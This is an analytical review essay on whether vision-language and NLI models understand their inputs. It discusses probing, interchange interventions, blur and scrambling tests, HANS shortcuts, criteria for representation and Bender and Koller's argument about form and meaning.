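*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) combines probes and interchange interventions to study VLMs that answer from expectation. It uses 197 pairs of images, each an ordinary picture and an edited copy with a different correct count. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three, and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" Other pairs show chess pieces, flags and logos.

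Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138, it gave the same answer after the edit. Changing the question to "Count the legs of this animal" barely helped, as the model still gave the same answer in 120 of 132 cases.

The researchers trained a non-linear probe at each layer to recover a count from one to nine from the state at the last prompt token. They trained the probes on a separate set of ordinary photos that the model had counted correctly, so the probes couldn't have memorized the edited images. When the model gave the familiar count for an edited image, they classed the true count as decodable if the probe at some middle layer gave it a probability above 50 percent and was over 90 percent accurate on held-out photos. The true count was decodable in 49.8 percent of these failures for the 3B model and 62.5 percent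 for the 7B model.

These shares are lower than those Veikherman and colleagues found for colors, materials and shapes, but they may still be too high. The rule accepts a high probability at any qualifying layer, so a fluctuating probe has several chances to hit the true count. A useful control would count how often the same rule finds "three" in the picture of the ordinary ostrich. In the remaining failures, the model may never have encoded the extra leg, or the probes may have missed it.

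The next test measured whether a change in the states goes with a change in the answer. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the probe's score for the familiar count from its score for the true count, and recorded how much this margin changed with the edit. They did the same with the model's output scores. At each layer, they then fitted a line to predict the change in the output margin from the change in the probe margin, allowing for differences between topics. When the change in the probe margin was one standard deviation higher, the change in the output margin was higher by 0.123 for layers 12 to 23 and by 0.876 for layers 24 to 35. With the second question wording, the figure for the late layers was 0.909.

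The rise also appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. It is weak evidence about how the models work, because a VLM computes its answer from the last layer's state at this token. The weak relation in the middle layers is more interesting, but less accurate probes could explain some of it, since probe accuracy rises sharply only after layer 16.

Swapping states gives more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the ordinary image and replaced the last prompt token's state at one layer with its state from the run on the edited image. They measured how far the output margin moved toward the true count for the edited image. The shift was small through the middle layers and began to grow around layers 21 to 23. It then jumped from 0.067 after layer 26 to 0.223 after layer 27, and reached 0.301 at the last layer.

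To locate the jump within layer 27, they also swapped the state before and after the layer's attention step. The move was 0.067 before attention, 0.227 after it and 0.223 at the end of the layer. In this model, much of the edit's effect on the answer therefore seems to reach the last token from other tokens at layer 27.

The swap at the last layer also shows how small that contribution is. It reproduces the output for the edited image, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole edit. The edit therefore typically multiplied the odds of "three" relative to "two" by only about 1.35 (*e*^0.301), far too little to overturn a strong expectation. The experiment shows where this small effect arises but doesn't explain why it isn't larger.

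The result also doesn't show that the model uses the image only in its late layers, because the researchers swapped only the state at the last token. Information about the third leg can reach that token only through earlier states at other tokens, and swapping the image tokens at the start would have the full effect. Swapping the last token's state in a middle layer leaves the ordinary image in place, so later attention may undo the change by collecting "two" from it again.

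The test of swapped states covered only Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so the evidence for the other two models is only correlational. Another experiment on the 3B model also pointed to the later layers. Fine-tuning on pairs from the same benchmark raised accuracy on a subset from 11.6 to 65.2 percent. Inserting the fine-tuned late layers into the original model produced most of that gain, while inserting only the middle layers gave 24.3 percent accuracy. The researchers treat this as a rough guide because layers from two versions of a model may not work properly together.

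### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were indistinguishable, and counted how many answers stayed the same at every step. A model that guessed at random on yes/no questions would keep its original answer through all seven steps in 1 of 128 cases. The accuracy figures in the table pool all 42,078 questions, while the last column averages over the benchmarks.

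| Model | Clear image, accuracy (%) | Strongest blur, accuracy (%) | No image, accuracy (%) | Same answer at every step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 48.1 |

With the strongest blur, the models did about as well as with no image, so the blur removed nearly everything useful. Their scores were 20 to 34 points lower than with clear images, which is evidence that all three models used the images on many questions.

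The researchers emphasize that the unchanged answers were still accurate. On RePOPE, which asks whether a named object is in a photo, overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3 percent of those were correct. The researchers conclude that benchmarks give credit for answers that don't depend on visual detail.

A model that relied entirely on the image could produce nearly the same figures. Asked whether there is a dog in a picture too blurred to show one, it might reasonably answer "no". Its answer would stay the same after blurring for every photo without a dog, roughly half of the total, and most of these answers would be correct. Overall accuracy would fall to around one half. The test is more convincing when the unchanged answer names something specific. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating and kept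 answering "hay" even as the picture became unreadable. The listed answer was "grains".

### Tracing causes inside the image encoder

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used a related method, causal tracing, to find which parts of an image encoder's states matter. They ran CLIP on a clean image and on a noisy copy, and measured how well each matched a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They then ran it on the noisy copy again but restored the clean state of one image token at one layer. The share of the lost match that this recovers is

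Γ = (*s*_patched − *s*_noisy) / (*s*_clean − *s*_noisy)

where *s* is the matching score. If the scores are 0.30 for the clean image, 0.10 for the noisy one and 0.20 after the restoration, Γ is 0.5.

Over 100 samples, how much a token mattered (Γ) barely correlated with its overlap with the described object (0.062). The correlation was also close to zero in larger VLMs, including Qwen2.5 and LLaVA, whether the researchers blurred the images or added noise. They infer that models draw on visual information spread across the image.

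Their measure of overlap makes this result hard to interpret. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. The researchers cite a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as a mismatch, but its patch could lie entirely inside the box. Other influential tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence for their view. Even these may contain information about the object, because self-attention in the encoder mixes information between patches. The results are preliminary, and a better test would use the share of each patch that lies inside the box.

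### Objections to intervening on states

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that erasure can remove the wrong feature. They proved that a probe for one property is likely to also use features that merely correlate with it, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. For example, suppose the first number in the hidden state (5, 0) encodes tense and the second encodes sentence length, and past-tense sentences in the training data tend to be longer. A probe for tense might then learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction changes the state to (3.2, −2.4), which keeps most of the tense information but changes the length from 0 to −2.4. In the worst case, repeated erasure destroys all the information the task needs.

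Least-squares erasure avoids much of the needless damage, but it also removes features that are correlated with the property. If past-tense sentences are longer, the class averages differ in length as well as tense, and the method will remove both differences. Elazar and colleagues' control, which restores the property after erasure, can reveal such damage. It is better to fit the erasure on data in which the property is independent of other features, as in Rozanova and colleagues' dataset, where lexical relation and monotonicity are independent of each other.

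*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises a different problem for interchange interventions that swap only part of a state. Such a swap can change the answer through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. Suppose the first number in a state is 1 for "running" and −1 for "resting" but has no effect on the answer, while the second affects the answer but is always 0. A researcher replaces the part of (1, 0) that lies along the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707) with the corresponding part of (−1, 0), which gives (0, −1). The answer changes because the second number is no longer 0, even though the model never used this state to distinguish running from resting.

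Swapping the whole state would have given (−1, 0) and left the answer unchanged. The objection therefore applies less to Geiger and colleagues' experiments on negation and Zhou and colleagues' on images, which swapped whole vectors. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and correct explanations can count as illusions under Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the swapped directions were trained and evaluated. Researchers can check for the problem by testing whether the part of the direction that affects the answer varies with the property in ordinary runs.

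The most general objection concerns how researchers match a network's states to the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. They found such mappings even for language models with random weights. These models couldn't work out which person in a sentence receives something, yet the swaps had the predicted effect every time. The mapping itself had learned the task, much as a powerful probe can when the model hasn't.

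The usual defense is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, or to swap states exactly as they are. Geiger and colleagues' 2020 experiment swapped the states unchanged, so a complex mapping can't explain its results, though the researchers did choose the location and the sets of examples by searching. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the search alone can find. But restricting the mapping assumes that the network stores information in a simple form. If it doesn't, a failed interchange may mean only that the researchers swapped the wrong part of the state.

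## Whether encoding and using an input amounts to understanding it

A model can use the premise and still compare it with the hypothesis in the wrong way. For example, a model might answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The table shows this rule applied to the hypothesis *The actor paid the judge*.

| Premise | Correct answer | Word-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
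| *The judge was paid by the actor* | Entailment | Entailment |
| *The actor was paid by the judge* | Not entailment | Entailment |
| *The tourists slept* | Not entailment | Not entailment |

The rule's answers depend on the premise, since they differ between the second and third premises. Swapping premises would therefore change its answers, and EMAP would show that it combines its inputs. Srikanth and Rudinger hold that a model must be sensitive to the premise to infer from it, but the rule shows that such sensitivity isn't sufficient.

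Such a rule can even do fairly well on real data. *SEA-NLI* tested one that labels pairs with the most words in common as entailment, those with the fewest as neutral and those in between as contradiction. The rule's F1 score was 57 percent on the unfiltered dataset and 40 percent on the hard version, which the researchers filtered to reduce differences in overlap.

### Three shortcuts based on shared words

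McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to find out whether NLI models use rules of this kind. It targets three:

- **Word overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made of its words.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so *The doctor near the actor danced* would entail *The actor danced*.
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so *If the artist slept, the actor ran* would entail *The artist slept*.

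MultiNLI encourages all three. Among its training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 are entailments and only 261 are not. In about half of the exceptions, only the premise has a negation, so a model can classify them correctly with another shortcut. These pairs make up only 0.6 percent of the training data, but models may have learned a looser association between overlap and entailment from the rest.

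For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model couldn't succeed by picking the more plausible event. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed: overlap | HANS, not entailed: subsequence | HANS, not entailed: constituent |
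|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (LSTM) | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (follows a parse tree) | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT got all 1,000 subject-object swaps wrong, such as *The judge called the lawyer* paired with *The lawyer called the judge*. People made errors too, but not in this pattern. Online workers scored 75 percent on the entailed pairs and 77 percent on the others, and three linguists averaged 97 percent overall.

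BERT could probably tell subjects from objects. The same pretrained model does well at matching verbs to their subjects, and McCoy and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on MultiNLI removed this ability. They argue that BERT had not learned from MultiNLI how subjects and objects affect inference. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100 percent on all six parts of the test. It also got the subject-object swaps right when the added data contained none. That fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because ESIM did the same without BERT's pretraining.

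In other cases the extra training seems to have created a new shortcut. When none of the passive premises in the added data entailed the hypothesis, BERT got every passive example with entailment wrong. When all of them did, it got every passive example without entailment wrong.

### Later results on HANS

Ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI still produces the same failure. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT trained this way scored 84.6 percent on MultiNLI, 52.4 percent on HANS and 9.5 percent on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Training it to discount shortcuts that were discovered automatically raised the last score to 54.3 percent, but with a spread of 19 points over three runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had found that models with similar MultiNLI scores can differ greatly on HANS.

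Large language models can take the HANS test from a prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6 percent without examples and 73.2 percent with several. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3 percent for Gemma 3 1B, where chance is 50 percent. Amplifying some attention heads that help the model process sentence structure raised its score to 54.9 percent. Gemma 3 1B is one of the smallest current models, so its score is weak evidence about frontier models. A high score from a frontier model would also be hard to interpret, because the HANS templates have been public since 2019 and may be in its training data.

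*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models do better on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences overlap more and are shorter. It measured overlap by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. This count tends to rise with sentence length, so the effects of overlap and length are hard to separate. Pairs with little overlap may also be harder for any reader.

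### Scrambled sentences

Another way to test whether models use sentence structure is to scramble the word order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 copies of each NLI item, shuffling the premise and the hypothesis separately so that no word kept its original position. The table gives results in percent for three models on MultiNLI.

| Model | Accuracy on original items | Items with at least one correct copy | Correct copies of items first labeled correctly |
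|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 98.7 | 70.7 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 96.8 | 77.5 |
| InferSent | 65.8 | 90.4 | 84.2 |

The figure of 98.7 percent means little, because a model that guessed at random would almost certainly label at least one of 100 copies correctly. The last column is more informative, since a model that ignored word order entirely would score 100 there. Including the items it first got wrong, RoBERTa's accuracy on scrambled pairs is about 67 percent, so scrambling lowered it by some 23 points. Sinha and colleagues call the models "largely invariant" to word order, which overstates the result for RoBERTa. Scrambling also leaves the give-away words in place, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from the hypothesis alone.

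The right answer to a scrambled pair is unclear. Sinha and colleagues argue that scrambled sentences have no truth conditions, so a good model should be undecided. But a reader who can reconstruct the sentences has good reason to give the original answer. RoBERTa may partly reconstruct them, since it kept the correct label more often when words landed next to the kinds of words that usually surround them. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that language models can restore some scrambled Chinese and Japanese expressions, especially when informative characters stay near their usual places.

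Two human experts labeled 58 and 38 percent of 200 scrambled pairs correctly. The researchers had selected pairs that RoBERTa labeled correctly, so the experts' lower scores don't show that RoBERTa is better at labeling scrambled pairs in general.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. Its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at 91 percent, and the share of items with at least one scrambled copy labelled correctly fell to 33 percent. A model would get about that share by giving every scrambled pair the same label, so RoBERTa had probably learned to detect scrambling. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) similarly made models more sensitive to word order by training them to mark scrambled text as invalid. A model could learn to do this and still use word overlap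 on normal sentences, so sensitivity to word order is not sufficient for inference either.

Recent reasoning models also tolerate some scrambling. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models received written solutions to competition mathematics problems with the words shuffled, and still answered 62 to 90 percent of the problems correctly. When given random words instead, they answered at most 3 percent correctly. Taking an answer from a finished solution may depend much less on word order than working out who called whom, so this result isn't evidence that the models ignore order where it matters. HANS is a better test of that because its swaps change the correct answer. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) tests whether models keep their answer when reordering leaves the meaning unchanged, using mathematics questions in languages such as Hindi that allow this. A model that understands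 the sentences should pass both tests.

### When a state represents the premise

Researchers often say that a model "represents" something when they want to explain its answers. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A model's states represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and a state could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

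A premise has many properties, so anyone who claims that an NLI model represents the premise has to specify which property they mean. In *A dog runs through the woods near a cottage*, for example, one property is whether the dog is running or resting.

A probe meets the **information** criterion if it can tell running dogs from resting ones in premises it wasn't trained on. Ravichander and colleagues found that models also encode properties their task doesn't need, so meeting this criterion is not enough on its own.

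To show that a model uses the difference between running and resting, the researcher has to make the two harder to distinguish for every plausible probe while leaving other properties nearly unchanged. The model should then become unsure whether *The dog is sleeping* is a contradiction or an entailment, but still judge *The dog is near a cottage* correctly. If it gets worse at both, the intervention probably removed something else. Checking only one kind of probe isn't enough. When Rozanova and colleagues hid the correct label from linear probes, their NLI model barely got worse.

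A test for misrepresentation needs an item that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model answers "entailment" for a premise about a running dog and the hypothesis *The dog is sleeping*, and probes recover "resting" from its state. The researcher then changes only "resting" to "running" in that state. If the answer switches to "contradiction", the original state misrepresented the dog. If the probes had instead recovered "running", the state would have been correct and later layers would have failed to use it. An interchange intervention can make the correction if the two premises differ only in the verb, though the usual objections to such swaps apply.

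Philosophers disagree about the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for studying what models believe. For NLI and VQA, the criterion is useful in practice because it separates errors in what a model encodes from errors in how the model uses a correct encoding.

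Harding's notion of representation is relative to a task, which fits BERT's results on HANS. BERT apparently used the difference between subject and object to match verbs to subjects, but not to judge whether a sentence entails the same sentence with its subject and object swapped. *Representation in large language models* favors a general account that is not relative to a task. That account would have to explain why a model that represents subjects and objects gets every swap wrong.

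States that encode word overlap could meet all three criteria too. The model would then represent how many words the sentences share, use this to answer, and sometimes get it wrong. Meeting the criteria therefore shows what a model represents, but not that the representation is enough for inference.

### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it receives. The claim had been under discussion since a long Twitter exchange in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation

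*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

between expressions *E* and the communicative intents *I* that people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A language model learns only to predict strings, and strings alone, they argue, don't determine how language relates to anything else.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a cable between two people on separate islands and learns to predict one person's replies to the other. It can keep up small talk after it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. But when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

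Another of Bender and Koller's examples closely resembles VQA. They imagine a model that trains on English text and on photos, but never on the two together, and is then asked "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" It would fail because nothing in its training connects words with pictures. Vision-language models do train on images paired with text, so the argument doesn't apply to them in its strict form. It doesn't clearly apply to NLI training either, because it is about pretraining on text alone, and Bender and Koller accept that a label such as "entailment" may provide information beyond form. They add, though, that a model might learn to find entailments without understanding the text.

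The strongest reply to Bender and Koller is that text contains more information about meaning than they allow. They argue that a model trained only on Java code couldn't learn to run it, where the meaning of a program is the way it turns inputs into outputs. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which give inputs with their expected outputs. Bender and Koller answer that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. But training a model to predict text already favors learning the pattern, since knowing what a program does helps predict the output in the test. The reply works well for Java, because inputs and outputs can be written as text, but less well for physical objects such as sticks.

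Other replies dispute the definition of meaning. As Harding summarizes them, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) and Pavlick (2023) suggest that a representation gets its content from its role among a system's other representations, and Pavlick adds a causal account of what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) hold that a model's words can refer to things because the model belongs to the right kind of linguistic community. On these views, a text-only model might mean something by "stick" without having seen a stick.

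### Understanding as a matter of degree

Some researchers look for understanding in the structure of a model's states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) starts from the idea that a thermometer carries information about temperature, and that probes can find this kind of information in language models. It argues that if mental representation consists of carrying information, nothing in particular prevents these models from representing the world.

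Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, treat working out who did what to whom as a kind of understanding closely tied to language. In the four language models they studied, representations of whole sentences reflected these roles only weakly, but some attention heads captured them reliably, whatever the sentence structure. They conclude that the models can extract the roles, but that the roles affect the models' representations less than people's. This suggests how a model could encode the difference between a caller and the person called without giving it much weight.

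The main objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. A thermostat carries information about temperature, uses it to control the heating and can be wrong about it, yet few people would say it understands temperature. Defenders of the standard can require more structure, such as separate states for the parts of a sentence that the model combines in the right way. Geiger and colleagues found something like this in BERT for negation, but only for a small share of their examples. Even if they had found it in every example, someone would still have to decide how much structure is enough for understanding.

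### Judging by behavior

McCoy and colleagues test what a model does on critical cases instead of probing its states. Their approach works equally well for a neural network and a program of hand-written rules. Bender and Koller also recommend testing models across many tasks, because the conventional meaning of a sentence doesn't depend on the task. On this view, a system understands to the extent that it gives the right answers across tests varied enough that simpler rules would fail.

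One reply is Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following rule books. No behavioral test could settle that objection. A more practical difficulty is that many rules fit any finite set of tests. After training on HANS-like pairs, BERT scored perfectly on HANS, but the experiments with passives suggest it could still learn a crude rule wherever the training data allowed one.

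People who judge understanding by behavior can reply that a behavioral test also exposed the rule for passives. That is a good reply for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, provided the tests include cases unlike its training data. Failures also need careful interpretation, since online workers got about a quarter of the HANS pairs wrong and nobody concludes that they don't understand English. The pattern of errors was better evidence than the score, because BERT's errors followed the shortcuts, unlike the workers'.

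### What probing could change

Bender and Koller accept that language models encode syntax and similarities between words but deny that this amounts to meaning, so probing can't refute their definition of meaning. It could, though, weaken their claim about what a system can learn from form. For example, probes have recovered the positions of pieces from Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. But the moves fully determine the board, so Bender and Koller could reply that the model has only learned more about form.

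Probing matters most to those who count structured representations as a degree of understanding. For them, a convincing failure to recover who called whom from the model's representations would be evidence against understanding, but a success would still need an intervention to show that the model uses this information.

People who judge understanding by behavior can use findings about hidden states to decide which tests to write. Suppose two models both score 95 percent on existing NLI tests, but erasing information about word overlap from their hidden states ruins the answers of only one. A researcher would then know to try that model on more pairs like the actor and the judge.
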